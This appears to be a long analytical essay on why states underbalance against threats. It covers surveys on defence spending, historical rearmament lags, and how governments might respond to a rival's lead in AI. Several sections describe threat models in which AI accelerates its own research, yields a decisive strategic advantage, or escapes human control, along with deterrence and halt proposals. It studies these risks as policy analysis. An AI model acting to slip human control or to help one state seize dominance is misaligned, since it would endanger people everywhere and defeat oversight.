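Even the experts' report did not bring the parties closer on what to do about China. The Trump administration's version roughly doubled the gap between them on whether using military force was acceptable, widening it by about nine points. In Schweller's theory, elite consensus requires agreement on the remedy as well as the threat. No version made people like the other party noticeably more. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had read nothing rated their own party 53 points above the other, and reading about China reduced the difference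 by at most three points, which could easily be chance.

Yeung and Xu later ran another experiment on the Chinese threat, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* They also found no change in hostility between the parties, but they dispute the idea that threats will drive Americans further apart. The safest reading of the two studies is that a warning about China does little to raise or lower partisan hostility, but its source can greatly affect whether people believe it.

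Myrick leaves open the possibility that threats unite some countries. The United States is large, rich and far from its enemies, and a small state next to a hostile one may behave differently. Myrick cites research on Greece, where threats from Turkey led to political centralisation. In countries such as South Korea and Israel, where the parties divide mainly over foreign policy, a threat could be even more divisive than in America.

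### How support changes when surveys mention the cost

Voters can agree that a foreign country is dangerous without being willing to pay for a response. European researchers have asked about this willingness in some detail since 2022.

*French Citizens' Support for Financing Defense Spending* (Boyer, Foucault and Garson, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave half of a sample of 1,544 Italians a news article about how a Russian attack could endanger Italy, in the weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. Those who read it became more favourable to military spending. When asked how to reduce Italy's debt, they were 11 per cent less likely than the others to choose military cuts over higher taxes, and 16 per cent less likely to choose them over domestic cuts. But they mostly chose neither option, rather than higher taxes or domestic cuts, which in practice meant leaving the debt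 for later.

Three weeks after the real invasion, the researchers again questioned the people who had not seen the article. Their views had moved in the same direction as those of the group that read it, but by less. They had also become somewhat more willing to accept tax rises and cuts elsewhere. The follow-up is useful because critics often doubt that people's reactions to an article in a survey resemble their reactions to real events.

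The Italian experiment varied the threat and kept the costs the same. Ordinary polls give a rougher idea of how people respond when asked about the costs. In YouGov's *What are Britons willing to do to increase defence spending?*, 56 per cent wanted to spend more. YouGov then offered 12 ways to find the money, and only one, a higher income tax on the very richest, had majority support. Ipsos' *Britons split on increased defence spending* mentioned the cost in its question, and in May 2026 only 37 per cent wanted an increase.

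That is a drop of 19 points, or about a third of the supporters. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of hearing about the cost, because two firms asked differently worded questions at different times, and Ipsos' own figure had been 48 per cent in March. An experiment would have to tell a random subset of respondents about the cost.

Opposition to particular ways of paying for defence is more stable. Half of Britons opposed higher defence spending if it raised their own taxes, 45 per cent if it meant less for public services and 42 per cent if it meant more borrowing. The figure for taxes had stayed between 49 and 51 per cent since February 2025, according to Ipsos (2026), although support for higher defence spending had fallen by 11 points in the last two months.

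Most people in a country can support rearmament even when no single way of paying for it has majority support. Sacchi, Buzzelli and de la Porte (2025), in *'Guns versus butter' in public opinion*, cite a Danish poll in which 36 per cent wanted to fund extra defence through higher taxes, 31 per cent through loans and 20 per cent through welfare cuts. Denmark has low debt and a government that strongly favours rearmament, so agreement should be easier there than in many other countries.

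Sacchi and colleagues surveyed 22,370 people in ten democracies, including Germany, Italy, Poland, Britain and the United States. Most opposed cutting pensions, social assistance or education to pay for the military. Opposition fell steadily from the radical left to the right, while people's worries about war and their economic position made much less difference. This partly supports Narizny's argument that left and right disagree about who should pay for arms, but the smaller effect of economic position counts against a strict class version of that argument.

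The French survey found less political division, probably because its question was about taxes instead of welfare. Its 1,313 respondents said whether they would accept lower defence spending in return for lower taxes. Those who thought the risk of war in the European Union fairly high were 23 points more likely to refuse than those who thought it very low. Belief that paying tax is a civic duty made almost as much difference, while party preference made little. Those who thought the risk of war *very* high were only 13 points more likely to refuse. Boyer and colleagues suggest that some of them may have given up on the state's ability to protect them, or may fear that more weapons would make war more likely. If so, frightening voters builds support for defence spending only up to a point. But each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show that fear caused the answers.

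### Did the invasion of Ukraine bring Europeans together?

In Italy, parliament united quickly but to little effect. Borri and Martini report that on 16 March 2022 a large majority in the Chamber of Deputies voted to commit the government to spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence. The parties had not agreed on where the money would come from, and Marrone reports that two years later spending was still at about 1.5 per cent.

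Agreement about Ukraine lasted longer. In 11 of the 12 countries covered by a poll that Euronews reported in June 2025, more people opposed than supported withdrawing military aid, even if the United States changed its own policy. Respondents also opposed lifting sanctions on Russia or pressing Ukraine to give up territory. This is impressive after more than three years of war, though none of these positions required respondents to accept a new tax.

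Europeans look much less united when they have to set priorities. Asked in 2025 where the European Union should invest, 50 per cent of Estonians chose defence, but only 17 per cent of Spaniards and 12 per cent of Italians did, according to Euronews' *Are EU citizens on board with higher defence spending?* (2025). Defence ranked seventh out of ten areas overall. European Pravda's *Most Europeans support increased defence spending* (2026) reported on a May 2026 poll that instead asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about national defence budgets. Most respondents supported an increase, except in Italy. The different wording probably explains much of the contrast, since defence gets less support when people have to weigh it against nine other areas.

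Feeling threatened also does not always lead people to support more defence spending. RUSI's *Who Will Pay the Cost of Freedom in Europe?* cites an EU survey of February 2026 in which more than two-thirds of people felt their country was under threat but only 34 per cent thought it should invest more in defence. Even Estonia had trouble sharing the cost. In 2024 its government announced a defence tax on consumption, incomes and company profits, so that everyone would contribute. By May 2025 it had dropped the tax on company profits, and the opposition objected that this defeated the purpose.

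In Germany, politicians went further than the public. TUM's *More Funding for Defense* found that 62 per cent of Germans feared a conflict between Russia and a NATO member in the summer of 2025. Leipzig University's *Survey* (2026) reports that the same researchers found majority support for higher defence spending, but not for exempting it from the constitutional debt rule. Parliament had already passed the exemption by a large majority. People preferred to take the money from social spending, but they may not support an actual proposal to do so. RUSI notes that two-thirds of Germans think the welfare state is too costly to sustain, but no particular reform has majority support.

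Paying for defence could also undo some of the unity that the threat created. The Centre for European Reform (2026) points out that past cuts to public services have increased support for far-right and populist parties, which tend to weaken European security. A government that cuts services to fund its army may therefore lose office to parties that oppose the military spending.

Fear of losing an ally has a more mixed effect. Boyer and colleagues describe an experiment in Britain, Sweden and Germany in which the threat of American withdrawal from NATO increased support for military spending but reduced support for defence cooperation within the alliance. The results support the view that American protection had kept European spending down. They also suggest that people may respond to an unreliable ally by wanting to arm their own country and trusting the alliance less.

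### Surveys and the historical cases

The American evidence fits France in the 1930s quite well, since Hitler's moves did not reconcile the French left and right. But France under the Popular Front and, more recently, Poland both rearmed during bitter political quarrels, so parties can agree to rearm while remaining hostile to each other. Myrick's finding that threats leave partisan hostility unchanged is therefore less worrying for balancing than the failure to agree on a remedy.

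The survey results fit less well with what countries do after an invasion. Argentina and Brazil were both badly divided when Paraguay attacked, yet they formed an alliance within weeks. No survey can reproduce the shock of an invasion, and few of Myrick's crises threatened American territory. Coser's condition may explain part of the difference, since an invasion is much harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem than a report about cyber attacks.

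Surveys also seem to overstate voters' resistance to paying for defence. Germany's Kiel Institute studied 150 years of rearmament and found that income and consumption taxes were still significantly higher 15 years after a build-up. Governments have repeatedly collected the kinds of taxes that people tell pollsters they oppose. However, the study would miss governments that gave up on rearmament because they feared their taxpayers' opposition.

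Most of this research surveys ordinary citizens, whereas Schweller's theory is mainly about leaders. Only Myrick's study of speeches observes politicians directly. Public opinion still affects leaders through how they expect voters to react, which they can misjudge, as Baldwin may have done over rearmament. Leaders can also choose who delivers a warning. The officials who named Germany as Britain's most likely enemy in 1934 were much like the nonpartisan experts in Myrick's experiment, but their report was secret, so voters heard about the danger mostly from politicians.

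## How long states take to respond and how fast AI could shift power

Britain's military advisers named Germany as the likely enemy in 1934, but the Cabinet did not approve an army to fight it on land until 1939. The decision lag is the time between the first signs of a threat and an effective response, and it is more dangerous the faster the threat grows. A lag of five years was dangerous when the rival was building tanks, and it could be far too long if a rival's AI systems were helping to build better AI systems.

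### The four stages of decision lag

A threatened state has to recognise the threat, agree on a response, extract the resources and field a capability. Recognition ends when policymakers accept that the danger is real, which may be years after an intelligence officer first reports it. Agreement ends when they settle on a remedy. Extraction ends when the government has the money, people and materials. Fielding ends when trained people can use the new weapons, or when an ally's troops have arrived.

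The domestic causes Schweller identifies slow different stages of a state's response. Divided leadership mostly delays recognizing a threat and agreeing on a response, while a fragmented society or an insecure government mostly delays extracting resources. Fielding forces depends more on factories, engineers and training, so a united country may not be much faster at it than a divided one.

The stages overlap, and a new government can reopen what the old one had agreed, so these figures are rough:

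| Case | Recognising | Agreeing | Extracting | Fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British army, from January 1933 | 1 year | 5 years | A few months | Unfinished in May 1940 |
| European NATO members, from March 2014 | None needed in Poland, 8 years in Germany | 6 months, on a loose pledge | 11 years | Unfinished |
| Soviet atomic bomb, from August 1945 | Days | 2 weeks | 4 years, together with fielding | First test in August 1949 |

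An invasion can shorten all four stages. Brazil more than tripled its regular army within a year of Paraguay's attack, but it mainly needed men and rifles, which are much easier to find than engineers.

### The Soviet bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet atomic project under a committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The war had ruined the country, but no parliament had to approve the project's budget, and Beria could use prisoners to build the plants. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, years before the Americans expected it to. A CIA estimate dated three weeks after the test still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

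Centralised rule clearly helped the Soviet Union agree on a response and extract resources for it, but helped less with recognising the threat. When one man decides everything, a state can act very quickly once he is convinced, but hardly at all before then. Soviet spies had reported on the Allied bomb project since 1941, but Stalin gave his own scientists only a small programme until Hiroshima, so the lag was nearly eight years counting from the first signs. In 1941 he also dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade.

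Democracies were not obviously slower than autocracies at building nuclear weapons. The United States took about three years during the Second World War, and Britain tested its first bomb less than six years after a few ministers secretly decided to build one in January 1947. Most members of Congress and Parliament did not know they were funding a bomb. How quickly a state acts seems to depend more on how many people have to agree than on whether it holds elections. A democracy can keep that number small for a secret programme, but not for conscription or a new tax.

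Even Beria could do little to speed up fielding the Soviet atomic bomb. Spies had supplied the American design, but the reactor that made the plutonium did not start up until June 1948.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Some analysts think AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could prevail over all its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI systems first take over most of the work of AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress and each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. The leading state then uses its systems to develop weapons, such as cyberweapons that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, huge drone swarms or much better missile defences. Finally, it uses or threatens force to shut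 down everyone else's AI programmes, which makes its lead permanent.

In the first step, a small lead in capability grows. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. While AI capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research cuts the doubling time to three months in both countries, the leader becomes four times as capable as the follower, although it is still six months ahead.

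The arithmetic doesn't support the stronger claim Amadori and colleagues report, that past this point the gap can only widen. Research may get harder faster than AI gets better at it, in which case growth slows and the follower closes in. The follower can also copy, which is usually easier than inventing.

The same paper describes two rival views. The first is that AI will automate a great deal of work but will not let any state overpower the rest. The second is that nobody will be able to control a system far more intelligent than humans, so the first state to build one will gain no advantage and may be destroyed along with its rivals. The dominance doctrine depends on AI being powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state and obedient enough to do so on command, and people who accept the first condition too rarely argue for the second.

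### Objections to a decisive lead

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle. A state that is far behind in AI can still destroy its rival's cities if enough of its missiles survive a first strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome.

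The attacker also needs to be nearly perfect. Suppose the weaker state has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives about 65 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per submarine, at least one survives about 10 per cent of the time, which would still deter most governments. But the chances may not be independent, because a new kind of sensor might reveal all the submarines at once. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, sensors would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Deterrence is therefore a strong objection for the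 next few years and a weaker one for later decades. It also does little to protect the many states without nuclear weapons.

Armies and industries may also be slow to adopt what AI makes possible. Someone has to test a new weapon, buy it, build it in quantity and train people to use it. Many of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would decide the outcome. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared the situation to a feast in front of someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Several large European armies have shrunk since 2022 while their budgets grew, which supports Danzig's view. Slow adoption helps the follower only if it uses the extra time, because its own army will be slow too. And some uses of AI, such as breaking into a rival's networks, need very little adoption.

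A lead is also worth less if rivals can steal the technology behind it. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, an American research group, think China could probably steal the recipe for training a very advanced system, and maybe the finished model. Theft helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but Beria had the design before he had a reactor. Similarly, a state can use a stolen model at once only if it has enough chips to run it. A stolen model also goes out of date. If the leader's systems double in capability every six months, a model stolen today will be half as capable as the leader's newest one in six months.

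The supply of chips and electricity limits everyone in the AI race. The constraints that the historian Ferguson (2026) lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* include the number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines, the power supply, a pool of a few hundred elite engineers, and the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. These limits could stop an explosive acceleration, but they do not necessarily help whoever is behind, because a chip shortage favours those who already have chips.

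Domestic politics also makes it harder for the United States, the leading state, to extract resources. Ferguson reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects there worth $156 billion in 2025. Even if a country has plenty of chips, its government may not be able to use them quickly, because private companies own them and have other customers. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is running. This measures the decision lag for the last two stages only.

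Together, these objections make it much less likely that a lead of a few months would be enough for a decisive advantage, though none of them shows that such an advantage is impossible. The dominance doctrine's best-supported claim is now that AI speeds up AI research, and its weakest is that a leader in AI could safely disarm a nuclear power.

### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic is one of the leading American AI companies. METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

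METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

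A doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger boost to research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The rough agreement between these figures is encouraging, although the equal weighting is an assumption and people are poor judges of their own productivity.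 Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If so, a government that is behind can't catch up with money and recruits alone, which are what extraction usually provides.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned METR's estimate into a forecast for the AI Futures Project. They all now expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company in 2027 would get more research from AI alone than from the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if recent progress continues in a straight line without accelerating further, AI reaches the first milestone by the end of 2027. Another simple method, based on how much staff say AI helps them, gives mid-2028 for the same milestone.

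The METR report was the largest single influence on this forecast, so the forecast does not independently confirm METR's findings. The group's view has also changed a great deal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By November they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration at under 4 per cent.

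A government can reasonably doubt the date, but waiting for the forecasts to settle would use up much of the time available. The end of 2027 is only 14 months after METR's report. A state that began responding when the report came out, and moved as fast as Stalin did after Hiroshima, would not finish until late 2030.

### What outsiders can see

States can't respond to a shift in power they don't notice, and AI is harder to observe than an army. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. Analysts can use satellites to find a data centre and estimate its power supply, but not to judge how good its models are. Pruet and colleagues warn that an important advance could happen in a small data centre with almost no outward sign.

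For example, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had to rely on the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which a foreign government would most want to read to judge whether the acceleration will last.

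Mowshowitz also observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The acceleration is clear only if one includes the company's unreleased models. Foreign analysts without secret intelligence could therefore have made a reasonable case for not responding.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, but it makes the problem hard to solve, because the details that would convince a rival government that it is falling behind would often also help it catch up. Even full access doesn't guarantee early recognition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

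Evidence may not be enough to alarm officials. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the government's problem was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. German leaders, for example, had plenty of information about Russia before 2022.

### A worked illustration of what delay costs

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Sarn leads Norland in AI, and Norland takes six months for each of four stages: recognising the danger, agreeing on a response, finding the resources and fielding the result. Its decision lag is 24 months. If Sarn's relative advantage doubles every 12 months, it grows fourfold before Norland's response takes effect. If it doubles every six months, it doubles during each stage and grows sixteenfold.

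| Decision lag | Growth if the advantage doubles every 12 months | Growth if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 24 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 48 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |

At the faster rate, Norland falls exactly as far behind during six months of argument over a tax as it does during six months of missed warnings. Better intelligence about Sarn would therefore do little good if parliament then took an extra year to raise the money. The calculation shouldn't be extended to a lag as long as Europe's eleven years. The right-hand column of the table would then reach about four million, and no real trend would last that long.

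METR's findings compare Anthropic mainly with its own past, so they do not show that any country's advantage is doubling. Suppose AI capability used to double every 12 months everywhere. If Sarn's capability now doubled every 6 months while Norland's still took 12, Sarn's advantage would double every 12 months, as in the slower case. If both sped up equally, the ratio between them would not change.

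A sixteenfold advantage in AI is also not a sixteenfold advantage in military power. It is unclear what the ratio would measure. Chip counts have a meaningful ratio, but an index of benchmark scores has no natural zero, so a score of 150 is not twice a score of 75, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Sarn would also have to turn its AI into weapons and trained units, and the objections about adoption and nuclear deterrence apply however large the ratio is. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, an infinite advantage as a ratio, yet Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

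The ratio can also understate the danger. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap that looks attractive at first and turns out badly only several decisions later. If the harm appears at the eighth decision, a planning system that looks seven decisions ahead will miss it, while one that looks eight ahead will avoid the trap. The second system looks only about 14 per cent further ahead, but that difference could decide the battle.

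## How governments could respond to a rival's lead in AI, and what would hold them back

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can try to catch up, find a partner, withhold chips or materials, negotiate a halt, or threaten to disable the rival's project. Only the first two are clearly balancing, but any of the five might keep a lead from turning into dominance. They make very different demands on domestic politics:

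| Response | What it needs at home | Who could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| National AI programme | Money, chips, electricity, land and engineers | Taxpayers, parliament, local residents, companies |
| Alliance or access deal | Leaders who agree on a partner and can keep their word | Rival parties, the next government |
| Limits on chips or materials | Legal authority and customs enforcement | Exporting firms |
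| Negotiated halt | Power to stop the country's own developers and admit inspectors | Companies, the legislature, the armed forces |
| Threat to disable a rival's project | A few leaders and the forces they command | Members of that small group |

Schweller's constraints should matter most for a national AI programme, which requires the government to draw heavily on society's resources, and least for a threat against the rival, which a president and a few advisers can make without raising taxes.

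### Catching up or bargaining for access

Most countries could not afford to catch up even if everyone at home agreed to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle the AI race, puts the cost of the American atomic bomb project at 0.4 per cent of US GDP. The same share of French GDP is about $13 billion, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance and China 15 per cent, which left 10 per cent for everyone else. Lack of means would therefore be enough to explain why France did not build a rival to the leading American models.

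Middle powers such as France have no leading AI developer but still carry weight as markets and regulators. Some also make things the leaders need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. They could keep supplying these in return for access to the best American models on the same terms as American firms. Threatening to deal with China instead would strengthen their bargaining position, but a government that relies on American troops would find it hard to carry out that threat. Middle powers could also ask the United States to design its most powerful systems to refuse to help coerce other countries. Washington would be reluctant to build a system it could not overrule, and outsiders would struggle to check that it had done so. Middle powers will have less to bargain with as the American lead grows.

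Whether such a deal counts as balancing depends on whom the middle power fears. If Japan helps the United States stay ahead of China because it fears China, it is balancing by external means. If it mainly fears American dominance, the same deal is bandwagoning, and Japan runs the risk Waltz described of ending up at the winner's mercy.

Export limits cost the treasury little, but the losses fall on a few firms, which have a strong reason to lobby against the limits. The target can also retaliate. China, for instance, refines most of the world's rare earths and could restrict their export.

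### Would rivals block a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think no state could safely try to win the AI race outright. A country that was first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, would either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable such a project before it succeeds, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could. Since every government can foresee this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke them, and to allow inspections that can distinguish a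 bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service.

The prediction that "states will not sit by quietly" applies structural realism to AI. It would have seemed just as safe in 1933, and Schweller's theory is about why it failed then. The paper's own precedents give it little support either. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither.

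Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the United States as the leader and China as the challenger:

| Claim | Estimate | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Its leaders may not take the idea seriously |
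| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | It may fear a war, or be unready to act |
| The United States backs down | 60% | Hawks may prevail, or think China is bluffing |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that the standoff slows AI by at least six months, but the second claim already includes such a delay. The figures imply a 42 per cent chance of a delay, and a 25 per cent chance that there is a delay and the United States also gives way. The result is quite sensitive to the inputs. Lowering each estimate by ten points would reduce it to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39 per cent.

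Two of the doubts are close to Schweller's concerns. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in America seem sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be caught unprepared even with excellent spies, because it is easier to find out what a rival has built than to predict what it will lead to. That would resemble Germany's mistake about Russia, which came from a shared misjudgement rather than from disagreement.

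The other doubt is whether China's institutions could decide to act. An attack on American soil would be a radical break with past policy, and there may never be an obvious moment for it, since computing power grows gradually. Delaney replies that vague red lines can still deter, and that strategic thinking can change quickly. Both points are fair, but they concern only what a government could rationally do. The British government could rationally have built an army in 1934, but it did not.

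Delaney also treats each country as a single actor, calling this "somewhat accurate" for China. Delaney admits that American companies make many of the key decisions, but expects Washington to take more control if China acts. This simplification matters most for the third claim, because the United States can back down only if its government can make the companies stop. Relations between the two are not always good. Segal recounts how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Anthropic's model in operations in Iran. Voters, however, might favour backing down, since few would choose a world war over a delay in AI. It is therefore unclear whether a more realistic picture of American politics would raise or lower the 60 per cent.

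A small group could quickly decide to use limited force or covert action, which depend little on social cohesion or the government's ability to extract resources from society. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how American presidents have used "limited" force without asking Congress first, reporting within 48 hours and ending hostilities within 60 days. The Trump administration said it needed no approval for its air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. For covert action, a president can sometimes inform only eight congressional leaders.

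This removes some causes of underbalancing but makes overbalancing easier. A few officials who wrongly decide that a rival is about to seize dominance could start a war before anyone can correct them, just as nobody in Paraguay could correct López.

### Can the leader reassure everyone else?

The leading state could try to make such an attack unnecessary. Patell and Guest ask how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this restraint and argue that it would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

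An aggressive state would also want to look restrained. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to the leading state whatever its intentions, and dominating its rivals is worth another 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. If a gesture of restraint means giving up something worth 40, both kinds of government would make it, so rivals couldn't tell them apart. If it means giving up 60, only the aggressive one would make it. A penalty of 120 for breaking the promise of restraint works better, because a restrained government would never incur it and an aggressive one would lose more than it gained.

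But AI might raise the prize from 100 to 1,000, and the penalty would then be too small. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions can change, for instance because it loses an election. A president who sincerely means to show restraint can't guarantee that the next one will. So frequent changes of government, which Schweller blames for weak responses to threats, would also make a strong state's promises harder to believe.

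Some of the proposed remedies are modest, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike, but even there the wording matters. One bill that Congress never passed covered only combat operations lasting more than a week, and an AI-assisted first strike might be over sooner. A bolder idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and that an aggressive United States might take the chips back.

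Reassurance may have a better chance when the adversary is unsure, as it probably would be, whether AI can bring dominance at all and whether America will achieve it. Even partial reassurance may then be enough to keep it from attacking. If the reassurance were also true, an adversary that did little would be nonbalancing, because it would face no aggressor.

### When a halt would serve both sides

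In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that the usual objection to a halt, that each country gains by cheating, does not always hold. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a catastrophe for both states. The choice depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

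The formulas in the paper's appendix can be applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, using the paper's lower setting for uncertainty about the technology. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too once it thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If its rival races, the state should keep racing until that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between these values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If the loser would still get 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

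The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because a slow, careful leader is its best chance to overtake. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both countries behave the same way. The leader should match a pause even if it thinks a catastrophe would be only 0.04 times as bad as victory would be good, while the follower should match one only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.1 times as bad as victory would be good.

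Roussel and colleagues concede that they treat nations as rational actors and leave out electoral politics, including the American parties' contest for the presidency every four years. This is a serious omission, because a cabinet split over whether AI could escape human control has no single view of how bad a catastrophe would be, and a president facing an election may care more about this year's growth. The paper cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but that support could fall once voters learn the cost, as British support for rearmament did.

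Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Better verification would help with the second problem, but the military's demand is a domestic political problem, since each government would have to overrule its own armed forces as well as its companies.

### France and China on the four causes

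Applying Schweller's four causes to AI involves a lot of guesswork. The ratings in this table are inferences, mostly from each country's politics in general rather than from evidence of how its leaders and public divide over AI:

| Cause | France (inferred) | China (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | The president takes AI risks seriously; agreement about a rival's lead is unclear | Agreement that AI matters, but doubts about superintelligence |
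| Elite cohesion | Low: no majority in parliament since 2022 | High in public; private divisions are hard to see |
| Social cohesion | Mixed: bitter politics, but people pay their taxes | Hard to judge from outside |
| Regime vulnerability | High for prime ministers, low for the president | No competitive elections, but a lasting fear of unrest |

If these ratings are roughly right, France will probably sign declarations quickly but be slow to pay for anything large. Its president can negotiate abroad without much help from parliament, while recent prime ministers have lost office over budgets. Potential partners also know that Emmanuel Macron has to leave office in 2027, so they may wonder how long a deal with him would last.

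China could probably extract resources faster than France once its leaders accepted that an American lead was dangerous. Segal writes that the Communist Party clearly commands the country's technology firms and steers them towards the state's goals, though their interests do not always coincide. But China's leaders might be slower to accept the danger if officials are afraid to contradict them. Stalin similarly did little about the atomic bomb until Hiroshima, then moved within weeks. Political unity also would not give China more advanced chips, so a weak Chinese response might still reflect a lack of means.

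### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments talked a great deal about AI in the autumn of 2026, mostly about making it safe. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a two-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

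*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), reports that Norway's prime minister texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, about the plan and got a yes within ten minutes. The exchange shows how quickly a few leaders can act when they don't need a budget, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast Canada could build a computing centre.

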